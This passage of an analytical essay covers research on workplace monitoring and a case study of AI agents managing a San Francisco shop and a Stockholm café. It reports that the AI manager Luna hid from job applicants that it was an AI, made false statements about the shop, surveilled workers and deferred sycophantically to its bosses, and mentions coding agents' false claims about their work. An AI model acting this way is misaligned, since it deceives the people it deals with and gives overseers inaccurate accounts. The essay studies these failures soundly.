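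So most of the measured gain came from using the record to assign work, and very little from using it to discipline anyone. A dispatcher can assign a load knowing that a truck will be empty in St. Louis at four o'clock, without knowing how its driver compares with the others. In Chicago Booth's *The Wireless Revolution*, Hubbard compares dispatchers' decisions to those that white-collar managers make about resources. The comparison suggests that an AI manager could benefit a lot from live information about who is free and which job is stuck, even if it never ranked its staff. A dispatcher can estimate a truck's arrival time from its location, but office work is harder to track because no sensor measures how close Ravi is to finishing the rebuild.

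### How measurement changed who owned the trucks

The cheap recorders instead affected who owned the trucks. A driver can speed, take a long break and still arrive on time, but the speeding wears out the truck. Drivers who own their trucks pay for that wear, so they have a reason to drive gently. But they can also refuse a load, so a dispatcher who has found a profitable return trip may have to haggle with them over it. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, reasoned that once a recorder shows how a truck was driven, the firm can own the truck itself and avoid the haggling.

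In 1987, when hardly any trucks had on-board computers, drivers owned 14.6% of the trucks in the sample. By 1992, the share had fallen to 10.1%, and a truck with a computer had about a 96% chance of having a company driver, compared with 85% for a similar truck without one. Firms that already employ their drivers have more reason to buy the computers, so this gap alone is weak evidence that computers reduced driver ownership. Baker and Hubbard therefore followed narrow market segments, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans from California. Driver ownership fell more in the segments that adopted more computers, and the relationship was strongest for long hauls, where drivers have the most opportunity to speed and then rest.

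Trucks with computers used less fuel per mile, and the difference was larger for company drivers than for drivers who owned their trucks, who already had a reason to drive carefully. This supports the view that recorders changed how people drove, even if they added few loaded miles.

The ownership result is less secure than the dispatching one. It rests mainly on the 426 segments, out of 3,676, that had both company drivers and driver-owners in both years. A simpler analysis of all the segments found an effect close to zero. Baker and Hubbard reply that nearly half of the segments had no driver-owners in either year, so computers could not have reduced the share of driver-owners there. That is a reasonable objection to the simpler analysis, and the 426 segments contain over 30% of the trucks.

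A companion paper, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2002), examined which firms did the hauling. The features that monitor drivers shifted work towards the fleets of the companies shipping the goods, while the features that help dispatchers shifted it towards specialist carriers. Better measurement can therefore change who works for whom as well as how hard they work. An AI manager that could see how a contractor did a job, as well as the result, might have a reason to hire more of its contractors as employees.

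### Restaurant tills and charity calls

Theft is easier to define than slacking, and some of it shows up in sales records. A waiter can take cash for a drink and then cancel the sale, or move the drink to another customer's bill. Restaurant Guard, a product of the technology company NCR, searches sales records for such patterns and sends managers a weekly report that names the employee. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied its introduction at 392 restaurants in five American chains, using about two years of records. Restaurants got the system at different times, depending on the installers' schedule and apparently not on how much theft they had, so the researchers could compare the change at restaurants that had just received it with the change over the same weeks at those still waiting.

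Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, more than a hundred times the fall in identifiable theft. Drink sales accounted for $927 of the increase. Drinks in this type of restaurant have profit margins of 60 to 90%, so the extra drink sales alone would have added roughly $560 to $830 a week to profit.

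The gap has two obvious explanations. The system reports only cases so blatant that a waiter couldn't defend them, so it may also have stopped a lot of theft that it never detected. Or waiters who could no longer steal may have sold more, because American waiters depend on tips and larger bills bring larger tips. Tips also rose slightly as a share of the bill, which favours the second explanation, since customers would have no reason to tip more if waiters had only stopped cancelling sales. The published version of *Cleaning House* (2015) considers other explanations, including that honest staff found the new arrangement fairer and that everyone felt more closely watched.

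Most of the improvement came from people who stayed. Waiters with a record of theft before the system arrived were more likely to leave afterwards, but seldom within two weeks of a report about them, so Pierce and colleagues think they mostly left by choice. Other waiters received 2.25 more hours of work a week, while the hours of known thieves didn't change. Managers seem to have used the reports more to assign shifts than to dismiss people.

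The restaurants chose to install their system, but in an earlier study, *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin and colleagues (2002) varied monitoring experimentally at call centres whose staff could report donations that nobody had promised. The experiment changed how often the company checked these reports. Many employees cheated more when checks became less frequent, as a purely self-interested person would, but a substantial proportion didn't respond. The difference was related to how well people thought their employer treated them. The audit rule, which assumes that anyone will slack if they benefit from it, therefore describes only some of the staff. An AI manager that used it for everyone would audit many people more than it had to, and might lose some of the goodwill that had made the audits unnecessary.

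More frequent assessment can also go with better work when nobody is suspected of fraud. *The Invisible Eye?* (Bhave, 2014) found that call quality tended to be better when employees were assessed electronically at shorter intervals. Part of this association could arise because better-run teams assess people more often.

### When monitoring doesn't help

The average effect of monitoring looks much worse than these cases. Siegel and colleagues combined 70 samples in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

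| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour (such as loafing or wasting resources) | 0.09 |

These correlations are small. If half of a workforce were monitored and stress followed a normal curve, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time. For performance, the figure would be almost exactly 50%.

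That average would hardly justify the expense of monitoring, but it covers systems that have little in common except that they record people. The field studies are concentrated in call centres, where work is highly standardised. In one of the laboratory studies, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Firms may also install monitoring where performance is already poor, which would hide a benefit. The trucking result is consistent with the meta-analysis, because dispatchers raised productivity there by using the information. Recording drivers should have no such effect if the manager does nothing with the data.

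What firms say about monitoring also seems to matter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any gain in performance. Workers had more positive attitudes when firms monitored openly and less invasively.

Performance targets may improve output but harm workers. Siegel and colleagues cite a study of airline captains who saved fuel, especially when they had a specific limit to meet. But their own analysis suggests that targets and feedback may worsen monitoring's effects on stress and job satisfaction. An AI manager that judged its methods only by output would keep the targets and might not notice the harm until people resigned.

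Watching one part of a job can also damage another. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins, then checked some students' work and penalised their mistakes. Checking improved accuracy only when the penalties were harsh, but it made students considerably less punctual under both harsh and mild penalties. It had no effect on theft, and about one student in ten stole. The waiters in the restaurant study moved their effort from stealing to selling, which their tips rewarded, but nothing rewarded the students for arriving on time. A manager needs to know what else people will do more or less of once it starts measuring one part of their work.

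People may also respond to what monitoring implies about them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Falk and Kosfeld ran an experiment in which one player decided how much to do for another, who could first set a minimum. Most players did less when the other set one. Many of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. A minimum requirement is not surveillance, so the experiment applies to cameras and trackers only if employees see them the same way, and some clearly would not. It is hard to see a tracker as an insult if the firm uses it only to find people after an accident, even though it records the same positions as one that times their breaks.

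Workers also learn to produce whatever activity the tracker counts. A mouse jiggler, a cheap device that keeps the cursor moving, makes workers appear active when they are away from their desks. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that the bank Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity. Other workers avoid monitoring by using their own devices. Siegel and colleagues note that employers' checks on private internet use matter less because employees can now use their own smartphones.

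Trackers of this kind can rate slacking above real work. With a mouse jiggler running, Tom could be asleep and still score higher than Ravi, who is thinking. Faking a truck's movements is much harder, because someone at the other end expects the cargo. A manager can guard against faking by comparing records that a worker would have to fake separately, such as computer activity and file changes. But Ravi would fail that test too, because his two hours of thinking would show up in neither record.

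### What AI adds to the record

Restaurant Guard searched for six kinds of theft its designers already knew about. Most records are less orderly, and until recently a person had to listen to, watch or read them. Suppose a call centre handles 10,000 six-minute calls a week. Listening to them all would take 1,000 hours and cost $30,000 at $30 an hour, so a supervisor listens to a handful. If an AI model can process a call for two cents, all 10,000 would cost $200.

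The same change makes it affordable to search months of video or every message in a project. OnLabor describes systems that already interpret video in franchised hotels and restaurants, and the AI manager Luna has used the cameras in Andon Labs' shop. A human supervisor who could listen to only five of Ines's calls might have happened to hear her five worst. An AI manager that heard all of them would not be misled by a small sample, but it could make a different mistake in every call.

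The accuracy of an AI model's judgements will depend on the question. Whether Ines offered the customer a refund is nearly a matter of record. Whether she was patient is a matter of interpretation, and whether she could have tried harder depends on what she knew, how tired she was and what other work was waiting. The model can answer all three questions equally fluently, and a manager who sees only the answers may treat them as equally reliable.

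Yang and colleagues' detector caught most of the coding agents' false claims, but it checked them against complete logs, and records of people's work are rarely that complete. OpenAI's AI judge came close to experts at grading office work, but it was given finished work, which is usually better evidence of quality than a recording of somebody doing it.

Video is likely to be harder still. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Fable 5.2 were both much less consistent on image questions than on mathematical and rule-following ones. A system that judges from video whether a cleaner has finished a room has to read images reliably.

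None of these tests measured how well AI detects slacking by people, so a firm can't safely rely on their accuracy figures. It would need to test the system on its own shifts, after establishing by some other means which of them involved slacking. If the true false-alarm rate is 10%, the firm needs about 384 shifts that it knows were honest to estimate that rate to within 3 percentage points. To estimate a 90% detection rate as precisely, it needs about 384 shifts that it knows involved slacking. If only 5% of shifts involve slacking, somebody would have to investigate about 7,700 to find that many.

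The firm would also have to repeat the test for different groups of workers. If the software mishears one accent more often than another, or mistakes an older cleaner's slower movements for idling, a good average can hide a high rate of false accusations against a few people. To test the software, the firm can ask some workers to slack on certain shifts, which is much quicker than waiting for real cases, but people pretending to slack may behave differently from people who hope nobody will notice.

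### Why most alerts can be false

Even a detector that sounds accurate will accuse mostly innocent people if slacking is rare. Suppose 5% of shifts involve slacking, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of honest shifts. Out of 1,000 shifts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slacking | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

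Of the 140 alerts, 95 are wrong, or about two in three. The firm would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 4.7% for half of the alerts to be correct, and to about 0.5% for nine in ten to be correct.

If the detector deters slacking, a larger share of its alerts will be wrong. Suppose slacking falls to 1% of shifts because workers fear being caught. The detector now flags 9 shifts with slacking and 99 without, so 92% of alerts are wrong. A manager who punished workers based on these alerts would mostly be punishing people who hadn't slacked.

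Counting alerts over a month helps, but it can still flag many honest workers over a year. In 20 shifts, a worker who never slacks will average two false alarms, while one who slacks on a quarter of shifts will average six alerts. A firm might reasonably decide to act at six. If false alarms are random, an honest worker has only about a 1% chance of reaching that threshold in any given month. Over a year, about one honest worker in eight will reach it at least once, which is more than 120 people in a firm with 1,000 honest employees.

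False alarms probably fall on some workers more than others. If Ravi often thinks without typing, a keystroke detector will flag him month after month, and each new alert will seem to confirm the earlier ones. A second check is useful only if it uses different evidence. Suppose it makes errors as often as the first detector, but independently. It would then confirm about 41 of the 45 correct alerts and only 9 or 10 of the 95 false ones, so about four in five of the confirmed alerts would be right. If it instead used the same video as the first detector and automatically repeated half of that detector's false alarms, more than half of the confirmed alerts would still be wrong.

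The detector can still save managers a lot of work. A flagged shift has a 32% chance of involving slacking, compared with 5% for all shifts. By investigating the 140 flagged shifts, a manager would find 45 of the 50 real cases without investigating the other 860 shifts. Investigating can be as simple as asking the worker. A driver whose truck stood still for two hours may have been waiting at a loading dock, and the manager can check his answer against the dock's record of when he arrived.

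## How AI managers have hired, supervised and dismissed people

The best-documented dismissal by an AI manager involved a shop worker who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Lateness is much easier to establish than slacking, because the manager can compare arrival times with the schedule and doesn't have to guess what the worker was thinking. The case therefore shows how an AI manager behaves when the problem is easy to measure.

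### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, under an agent called Luna, and a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. (Luna is unrelated to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Luna.)

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, the prices and the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It ran the shop through email, a phone line and the security cameras. Mona had similar powers, including hiring staff and ordering supplies, according to *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026).

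Both agents had human backup. Andon Labs employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and Fortune (2026) quotes its promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "for now". Lukas Petersson, one of the two founders, said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day and asks "the Board" for help when it meets a broken tool, a missing capability or a strategic uncertainty. A worker's repeated lateness fits none of these categories, so the arrangement gave Luna no particular reason to raise it.

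| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| AI manager | Luna | Mona |
| Underlying model | Claude (accounts differ on the version) | Gemini |
| Starting budget | $100,000 | Just over $21,000 |
| Money left | $61,200 after five months | Under $5,000 after about a month |

The café's figures come from Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) and The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, and the shop's balance from Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. (The Hustle has the shop losing $62,000, probably because somebody mistook the balance for the loss.)

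The finances of one new shop can't show how well Luna handled its staff. Petersson blamed the shop's losses on Luna's lenient management and lack of business sense, but rent may explain most of them. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that the lease costs $7,500 a month. If Luna's budget covers the rent, five months of it would come to $37,500, nearly the whole loss of $38,800. A stricter manager would have had to pay that rent too.

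### Hiring by telephone

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants in phone calls of 5 to 15 minutes. Some received an offer after a single call. Petersson told Good Morning America that Luna sometimes got "a bit too excited" and offered the job after about three minutes. Luna also rejected people with very good CVs, including computer scientists, because they had no retail experience. The founders thought some of these applicants would have suited the shop, but they say they only observed the hiring.

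Luna's preference for retail experience may have been reasonable. The job was to serve customers, and a student who applied out of curiosity about an AI boss might have left once the novelty wore off. The short calls are a bigger weakness, because an interviewer can find out in three minutes whether someone has worked in a shop but can learn little about whether they will turn up on time.

Luna recommended dismissing one of its first hires. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna had hired three people by then, which is far too few to judge its hiring by. If one hire in ten turns out badly, a manager who hires three people has a 27% chance of making at least one bad hire.

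Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI system unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in the job advertisement would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants". That may well be true, and it gives an AI manager with a hiring target a motive to hide something that matters to the people it hires. In an error unrelated to judging people, Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the San Francisco shopfront, apparently because it couldn't work a website's location menu. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, lists this error, Luna's surveillance of employees and its false statements about the shop.

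### Time off and late arrivals

Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for leave and gave no formal warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals, according to TechFeed's summary of a report by The Decoder. A human manager might also approve every request if all were reasonable. But if one in ten deserved refusal, a manager who judged each correctly would approve 26 in a row only about 6% of the time. Some of these requests probably did deserve refusal, since seven came at less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary that seems to have been written by an AI agent.

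In Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations*, a barista in Stockholm gave a different account. He said that the pay was competitive but that Mona often contacted him outside working hours and overlooked requests for time off. Both accounts can be true, because a manager that approves every request it handles may still miss some, and an approval rate calculated from its decisions would leave those out.

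Generosity could also harm the people it was meant to help. One employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, and Luna agreed. In California, a seventh consecutive day of work can entitle an employee to extra pay, so the schedule exposed Andon Labs to a legal claim. LobsterBlog says Luna broke the law, while The Hustle says it nearly did. Luna later wrote that it had been "optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one".

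Luna was often absent. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised them to. A human manager would normally put someone in charge of the till before going out for an hour.

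Staff who have spoken publicly disagree about what it was like to work for an AI manager. Ynet quotes workers who found reporting to an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting". The employee whom Pirate Wires met in the shop said it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about Luna's failure to make money than about its power to dismiss him.

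### The dismissal, step by step

The fullest account is TechFeed's, with details from The Star and Pirate Wires.

1. Six days before the hiring, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal.
2. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. The worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. The worker also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.
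3. Somebody at Andon Labs asked Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit".
4. Luna found the handbook and advised a warning.
5. A researcher pointed out that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning.
6. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It offered an alternative, a final written warning followed by a two-week improvement plan.
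7. Luna advised that a person should break the news in conversation. Andon Labs' staff reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

The accounts disagree about whether any warnings came first. The Next Web and Ynet describe months of escalating warnings and extra training, while Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, says that Luna issued no warning at all. TechFeed reports a written warning but also says that neither agent had ever warned anyone for being late. Both can be true if the written warning was for something else, such as the snacks.

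The reports also disagree about which model was used. The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8, The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the OECD's April summary mentions models from both Anthropic and Google. Andon Labs may have changed models between April and August. If it did, a weaker model may have forgiven much of the lateness and a stronger one recommended the dismissal, so the months of inaction would be less useful for judging the stronger model.

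### Memory, initiative or leniency

Luna had all the measurements it needed to apply the handbook's threshold for a warning, which was three late arrivals within 30 days. A worker who is late for 17 of every 23 shifts will be late for the third time after about four shifts. Luna recorded only six late arrivals, but even those were enough for a warning if at least three fell within 30 days.

A clock can settle every part of the rule except whether a late arrival was "unexcused". Luna answered late arrivals with "no worries", which an employee could reasonably take as an excuse. The reply also removed any deterrent, since by the audit rule a manager who detects every lapse but penalizes none gives nobody a reason to change.

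A failure of memory explains part of the delay. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that works for months has to store notes and look them up later. A rule it doesn't look up doesn't affect what it does. But even after Luna had the handbook again, it didn't immediately handle the case firmly.

How to interpret Luna's first advice depends on which account is right. Ynet says Luna recommended a formal warning, which the handbook prescribed for a worker without an earlier one. If Luna had not retrieved the earlier warning, it applied the rule correctly to an incomplete record, and its memory had failed a second time. TechFeed says Luna proposed only a verbal caution, which was milder than its own rule required.

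Luna also failed to take initiative. It replied to people who came late, so it had noticed them, but nothing in its routine led it to decide what to do about repeated lateness. Goryachev suggests a regular report listing every policy that a manager hasn't enforced over a given period. An ordinary program without AI could count late arrivals each week, compare the total with the handbook and prompt Luna for a decision. Here it would have done so within the first week or two of full-time work. This is a simple remedy for both forgetting and inaction, but it wouldn't determine what Luna decided.

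The best evidence of leniency is that Luna and Mona approved every request for leave, and that Luna paid above market rates and raised its offers when applicants negotiated. A lost handbook can't explain these decisions. LobsterBlog reports that in Andon Labs' tests of conflicts between an employee and the business, GLM 5.2 sided with the employee 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. Leniency therefore varies between models, and an owner can get more or less of it by choosing a different one.

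Luna's leniency towards the worker and its advice to dismiss them may have had the same cause. LobsterBlog, drawing on Time's report, says that Luna recommended dismissal only after the human manager had made clear that they wanted it. An overly agreeable model will tend to reassure an employee who apologises for being late, and to agree with a boss who asks whether that employee is the right fit. If that happened here, the recommendation reflects what Andon Labs wanted more than Luna's judgement of the worker.

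Andon Labs could separate these explanations fairly easily by replaying the 23 shifts with the handbook permanently in Luna's instructions and a weekly count of late arrivals. If Luna still let everything pass, leniency would be the main fault. Andon Labs could also ask Luna a neutral question, such as what it would advise about each member of staff.

Luna had the clock data for months but did nothing with it, and a human had to step in. An extra sensor would not have helped, which is a problem for people who expect better measurement to make AI managers reliable. The case is also awkward for people who want to keep human judgement, because they mostly defend it for work that nobody can measure, and a clock measured this perfectly well.

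There is also a case for some reluctance to dismiss people. In Success, Oliver Kayas of Liverpool Business School describes algorithms that propose disciplinary action against an employee who has missed a target, without access to facts such as a bereavement. A rule that automatically dismissed people after a set number of late arrivals would have acted much sooner than Luna, but it would have treated a grieving worker the same as a careless one. To tell them apart, whoever applies the handbook has to ask why the person was late.

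### Replaying the decision with other models

Andon Labs gave the same scenario to seven AI models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal in all three runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. More capable models generally recommended dismissal more consistently. After someone on X predicted that OpenAI's old GPT-4o would never fire anyone, Andon Labs tested that model too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattering its users, which may explain the low rate.

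Three runs per model are too few to rank the models closely. A model that recommended dismissal in all three runs might do so as little as 37% of the time, and a model that recommends it half the time will give the same answer in all three runs in a quarter of such tests. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, so the models probably do differ. If all seven had chosen at random with even odds, at least five would each have been consistent across their three runs only about 1% of the time.

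A larger problem is that all the runs concerned one worker, whom almost any manager would have been entitled to dismiss. A model that recommended dismissing everybody would have scored perfectly. To find out whether capable models judge staff better or are just harsher, Andon Labs would also need files on workers who deserve to stay, including some with a good reason for bad attendance. It could give the same files to experienced shop managers. Petersson says that a human boss "would have fired this person much earlier", which is plausible but untested.

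Petersson finds the trend worrying. According to LobsterBlog, he told Time that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and to follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The replays are consistent with his view, but also with the more reassuring possibility that better models are just better at reading a long record.

### Hiring the replacement

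Luna then looked for a successor. The applicant it favoured had changed jobs often and showed other warning signs. Andon Labs again replayed the decision three times on each of seven models, and the models recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 runs. They took the frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience.

Andon Labs then reminded the models of the trouble with the previous employee, and in 18 of the 21 runs they advised checking references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's references, but went ahead with a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring the applicant. The models made the same recommendation in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then required at least one confirmed reference. Nobody could confirm one, so the applicant didn't get the job.

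| Stage | Replays out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Recommended hiring at first | 21 |
| Wanted references once reminded of the dismissed worker | 18 |
| Recommended hiring after the trial shift, with no reference confirmed | 17 |

A trial shift is a sensible test of whether somebody can serve customers, but a poor test of reliability. Even the dismissed worker, who was on time for 6 of 23 shifts, would have had about a one in four chance of arriving on time for a trial at that rate. The chance was probably higher, since people make an effort when they want a job. References would have been the only evidence of the applicant's behaviour over months, but they were missing.

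The agreement between models is more troubling here than it was over the dismissal. A company might ask several models to vet applicants in the hope that one will notice what another missed, but every model made the same recommendation about this applicant, so a second opinion would have added nothing. In the replays, the models also dropped a precaution as soon as it became inconvenient, though most of them had just endorsed it. The replays can't show whether the recommendation was wrong, because they cover a single applicant whom nobody ended up employing.

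Hiring was harder for Luna than dismissal in one respect, because it had a full record of the worker's 23 shifts but almost no reliable information about the applicant. An explicit requirement helped in both cases, though a person had to insist on it each time. The handbook gave Luna a standard it could apply when somebody pointed to it, and the rule about references stopped a hire that Luna would have made based on its overall impression.

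### AI interviewers with human recruiters

AI systems did better in a much larger study of hiring, though they had less to do. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a field experiment with a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. In every group, human recruiters then used the interview and a standardised test to decide whom to hire.

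Compared with human interviews, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after a month, although professional recruiters had predicted that they would do worse. Because the last two figures are close, people hired through AI interviews seem to have been about as likely to stay for the month as those hired through human interviews. If the AI interviewer had merely helped weaker applicants look good, a larger share of its hires should have left.

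The transcripts show that AI interviews drew out more of the information that recruiters use in hiring decisions, which may explain why the approach worked. Applicants rated the experience about as highly as a human interview, and 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI. This is hard to reconcile with Luna's assumption that dealing with an AI system would put off good applicants, though applying to a large recruitment company for a call centre job is different from agreeing to have an AI boss.

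In the experiment, an AI interviewer collected the evidence and human recruiters judged it, so the result doesn't show that an AI system can choose employees. The recruiters also adjusted their judgement, giving more weight to the standardised test when an AI had conducted the interview. Staying for a month doesn't prove that somebody is good at the job either. The worker Luna hired would have counted as a success by that measure for as long as nobody acted on their lateness.

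Still, the comparison suggests separating the interview from the hiring decision. Luna's interviews went wrong partly because a single system conducted the call, set the standard and made the offer, sometimes within three minutes. An AI manager could give everyone an interview of the same length with the same questions, then leave the decision to a separate step with fixed requirements. Jabarian and Henkel didn't test whether that second step needs a person, since a person made the decision in all of their groups.

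### Managing people by communication alone

Agachan and colleagues report that an AI manager raised the performance of teams of human workers in an experiment by Zohrehvand and co-authors. The manager coordinated the workers through communication alone and had no other power over them. The experiment was pre-registered, meaning the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. Zohrehvand also ran the Leiden experiment with two other researchers, in which giving an AI manager the authority to order revisions made AI workers' reports slightly worse.

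The two experiments can't establish that AI managers should advise rather than command, because one had human workers and the other AI workers, their tasks differed, and nobody gave the human teams an AI manager with real authority for comparison. But the results fit the evidence from trucking, where most of the measured benefit came from telling people where to go next and very little from disciplining them. An AI manager can easily find out who is doing what, which it needs to know to coordinate people, but disciplining them also requires it to start an unpleasant conversation and hold to its decision.

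Communication alone would not have solved Luna's problem, because the worker ignored instructions and a manager without authority can respond only by sending another message. The experiment therefore supports using AI managers with people who are willing to cooperate, but it doesn't show how those managers should handle workers who refuse.

Even a small decision by an AI manager can affect how people see it. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) describes an experiment in which team members talked in a chatbox and had to agree on an answer. The best player received an extra 50 pence. In some teams, members chose that player by rating one another's contributions. In others, a manager chose, supposedly on the basis of problem-solving and communication. Participants in these teams learned whether the manager was a human or an AI and, in some cases, the manager's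 gender. As the title states, the gender bias people showed towards human managers extended to AI managers.

When staff are asked to judge an AI manager, their answers will therefore partly reflect the name and voice it was given. Luna and Mona both have women's names, and the reports about them usually call Luna "she". An owner who surveyed the staff at Andon Market would struggle to separate their opinion of Luna's decisions from their reaction to its name and voice, unless another shop had the same manager under a different name.

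## What human managers add, and whether it can be replaced

People who want to keep human managers tend to make four claims together: managers know things that aren't recorded, they can weigh qualities that nobody measures, workers trust their promises and accept their judgments, and somebody can be held responsible when a decision goes wrong. An AI manager might match human managers on one of these and fall short on another, so each claim needs its own evidence.

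### How much a good manager is worth

These claims matter because managers appear to make a substantial difference to output. In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015) used one company's records of its technology-based service workers' productivity under different supervisors. They estimate that replacing a boss from the bottom 10% with one from the top 10% raises a team's output by more than adding a worker to a team of nine would, or more than 11%. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave.

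This shows that good management is valuable, but the manager need not be human. If boss quality follows a normal curve and the gap in output between the best-led and worst-led teams is about 11%, an AI manager as good as the median boss would raise the output of the worst-led teams by roughly 5.5% and lower that of the best-led teams by the same amount. A firm that put it in charge of every team would produce about as much as before and save the managers' salaries. The workers' output was also measurable, and AI managers should be most competitive with human ones on work of that kind.

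In *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, Virginia Minni identified one way good managers make a difference. She used ten years of personnel records from a multinational, covering 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers, and classed managers as good if the firm had promoted them quickly. The firm rotated managers between teams, so she could compare workers who happened to get a good manager with those who didn't.

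Good managers moved more people to other jobs, sideways and upwards. Seven years after the change of manager, the workers earned 30% more and did better on objective performance measures, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The value of good management, and also talent allocation* (2025). The gains outlasted the manager's time at the firm. Minni estimates that doubling the share of good managers would raise output per worker at a site by 61%. That figure deserves more caution than the pay result because it describes a change to a whole site, while a rotation changes one team's manager.

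The improvement in objective performance makes it less likely that managers' connections explain the better-paid jobs. Quick promotion could be a sign of good connections, and a well-connected manager can find people such jobs without matching them any better.

Matching people to jobs is the assignment problem again, except that the value of each match is now a guess about how someone would do in a job they have never held. A good manager presumably bases that guess on months of working with the person. An AI manager might guess less accurately about each person but consider every vacancy in the firm, whereas a human manager knows of only a few.

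An AI manager could also have less reason than a human one to hold on to workers who would do better on another team. If Tom's manager sends him to a team that suits him better, her own team's output drops now and the gain shows up later in the other team's results. An AI manager scored on one team's monthly results would have the same reason to keep him, but one that assigned work across the whole firm would not.

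### What managers know that no record holds

A human manager may know that one worker is looking after a sick parent, that a customer can't stand another, or that a third is bored and about to leave. This knowledge matters mainly for managing human workers, since an AI worker's log records nearly everything it did.

Hiring offers a fairly clean test of how useful such knowledge is, because a firm can compare managers who rely on it with managers who rely on a score. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers were told whether each applicant had scored in the top, middle or bottom group. The firms encouraged managers to use the result but let them overrule it. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times,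 and workers hired after its introduction stayed about 15% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who overruled a hiring test more often hired people who left sooner. If managers overruled the test because they knew something it missed, those who did so often should have ended up with hires at least as good as everyone else's.

That doesn't mean the managers knew nothing. Suppose the test and the interview both estimate how well an applicant will do, and their errors are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. If the manager gives the interview a weight of *k* and the test the rest, the variance of the combined error is

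(1 − *k*)² + 4*k*²

Ignoring the interview gives an error of 1. Giving it a weight of 0.2 reduces the error to 0.8, so the interview contains useful information. But weighting the interview and the test equally raises the error to 1.25, and any weight on the interview above 0.4 gives a larger error than ignoring it. A manager who learns something real from an interview can therefore still decide worse than the test alone if she trusts her own judgment too much.

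This result has limits, first because staying in a job isn't the same as doing it well. The managers' main duty was also to fill vacancies, so some may have knowingly chosen someone they could hire quickly over someone likely to stay longer. Finally, the test could be checked against many similar jobs, whereas no test has a track record of predicting who can rebuild a particular payment system.

For jobs like the ones in the study, though, it is sensible to keep using the manager's knowledge but remove her veto. She could write down her impression of each applicant before seeing the score, and the firm could weight it by how accurate her past impressions were. An AI manager could easily run this process, with human colleagues supplying the impressions. However, people who no longer make the decision may stop observing carefully, or may exaggerate to get the result they want.

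### Judging qualities that nobody measures

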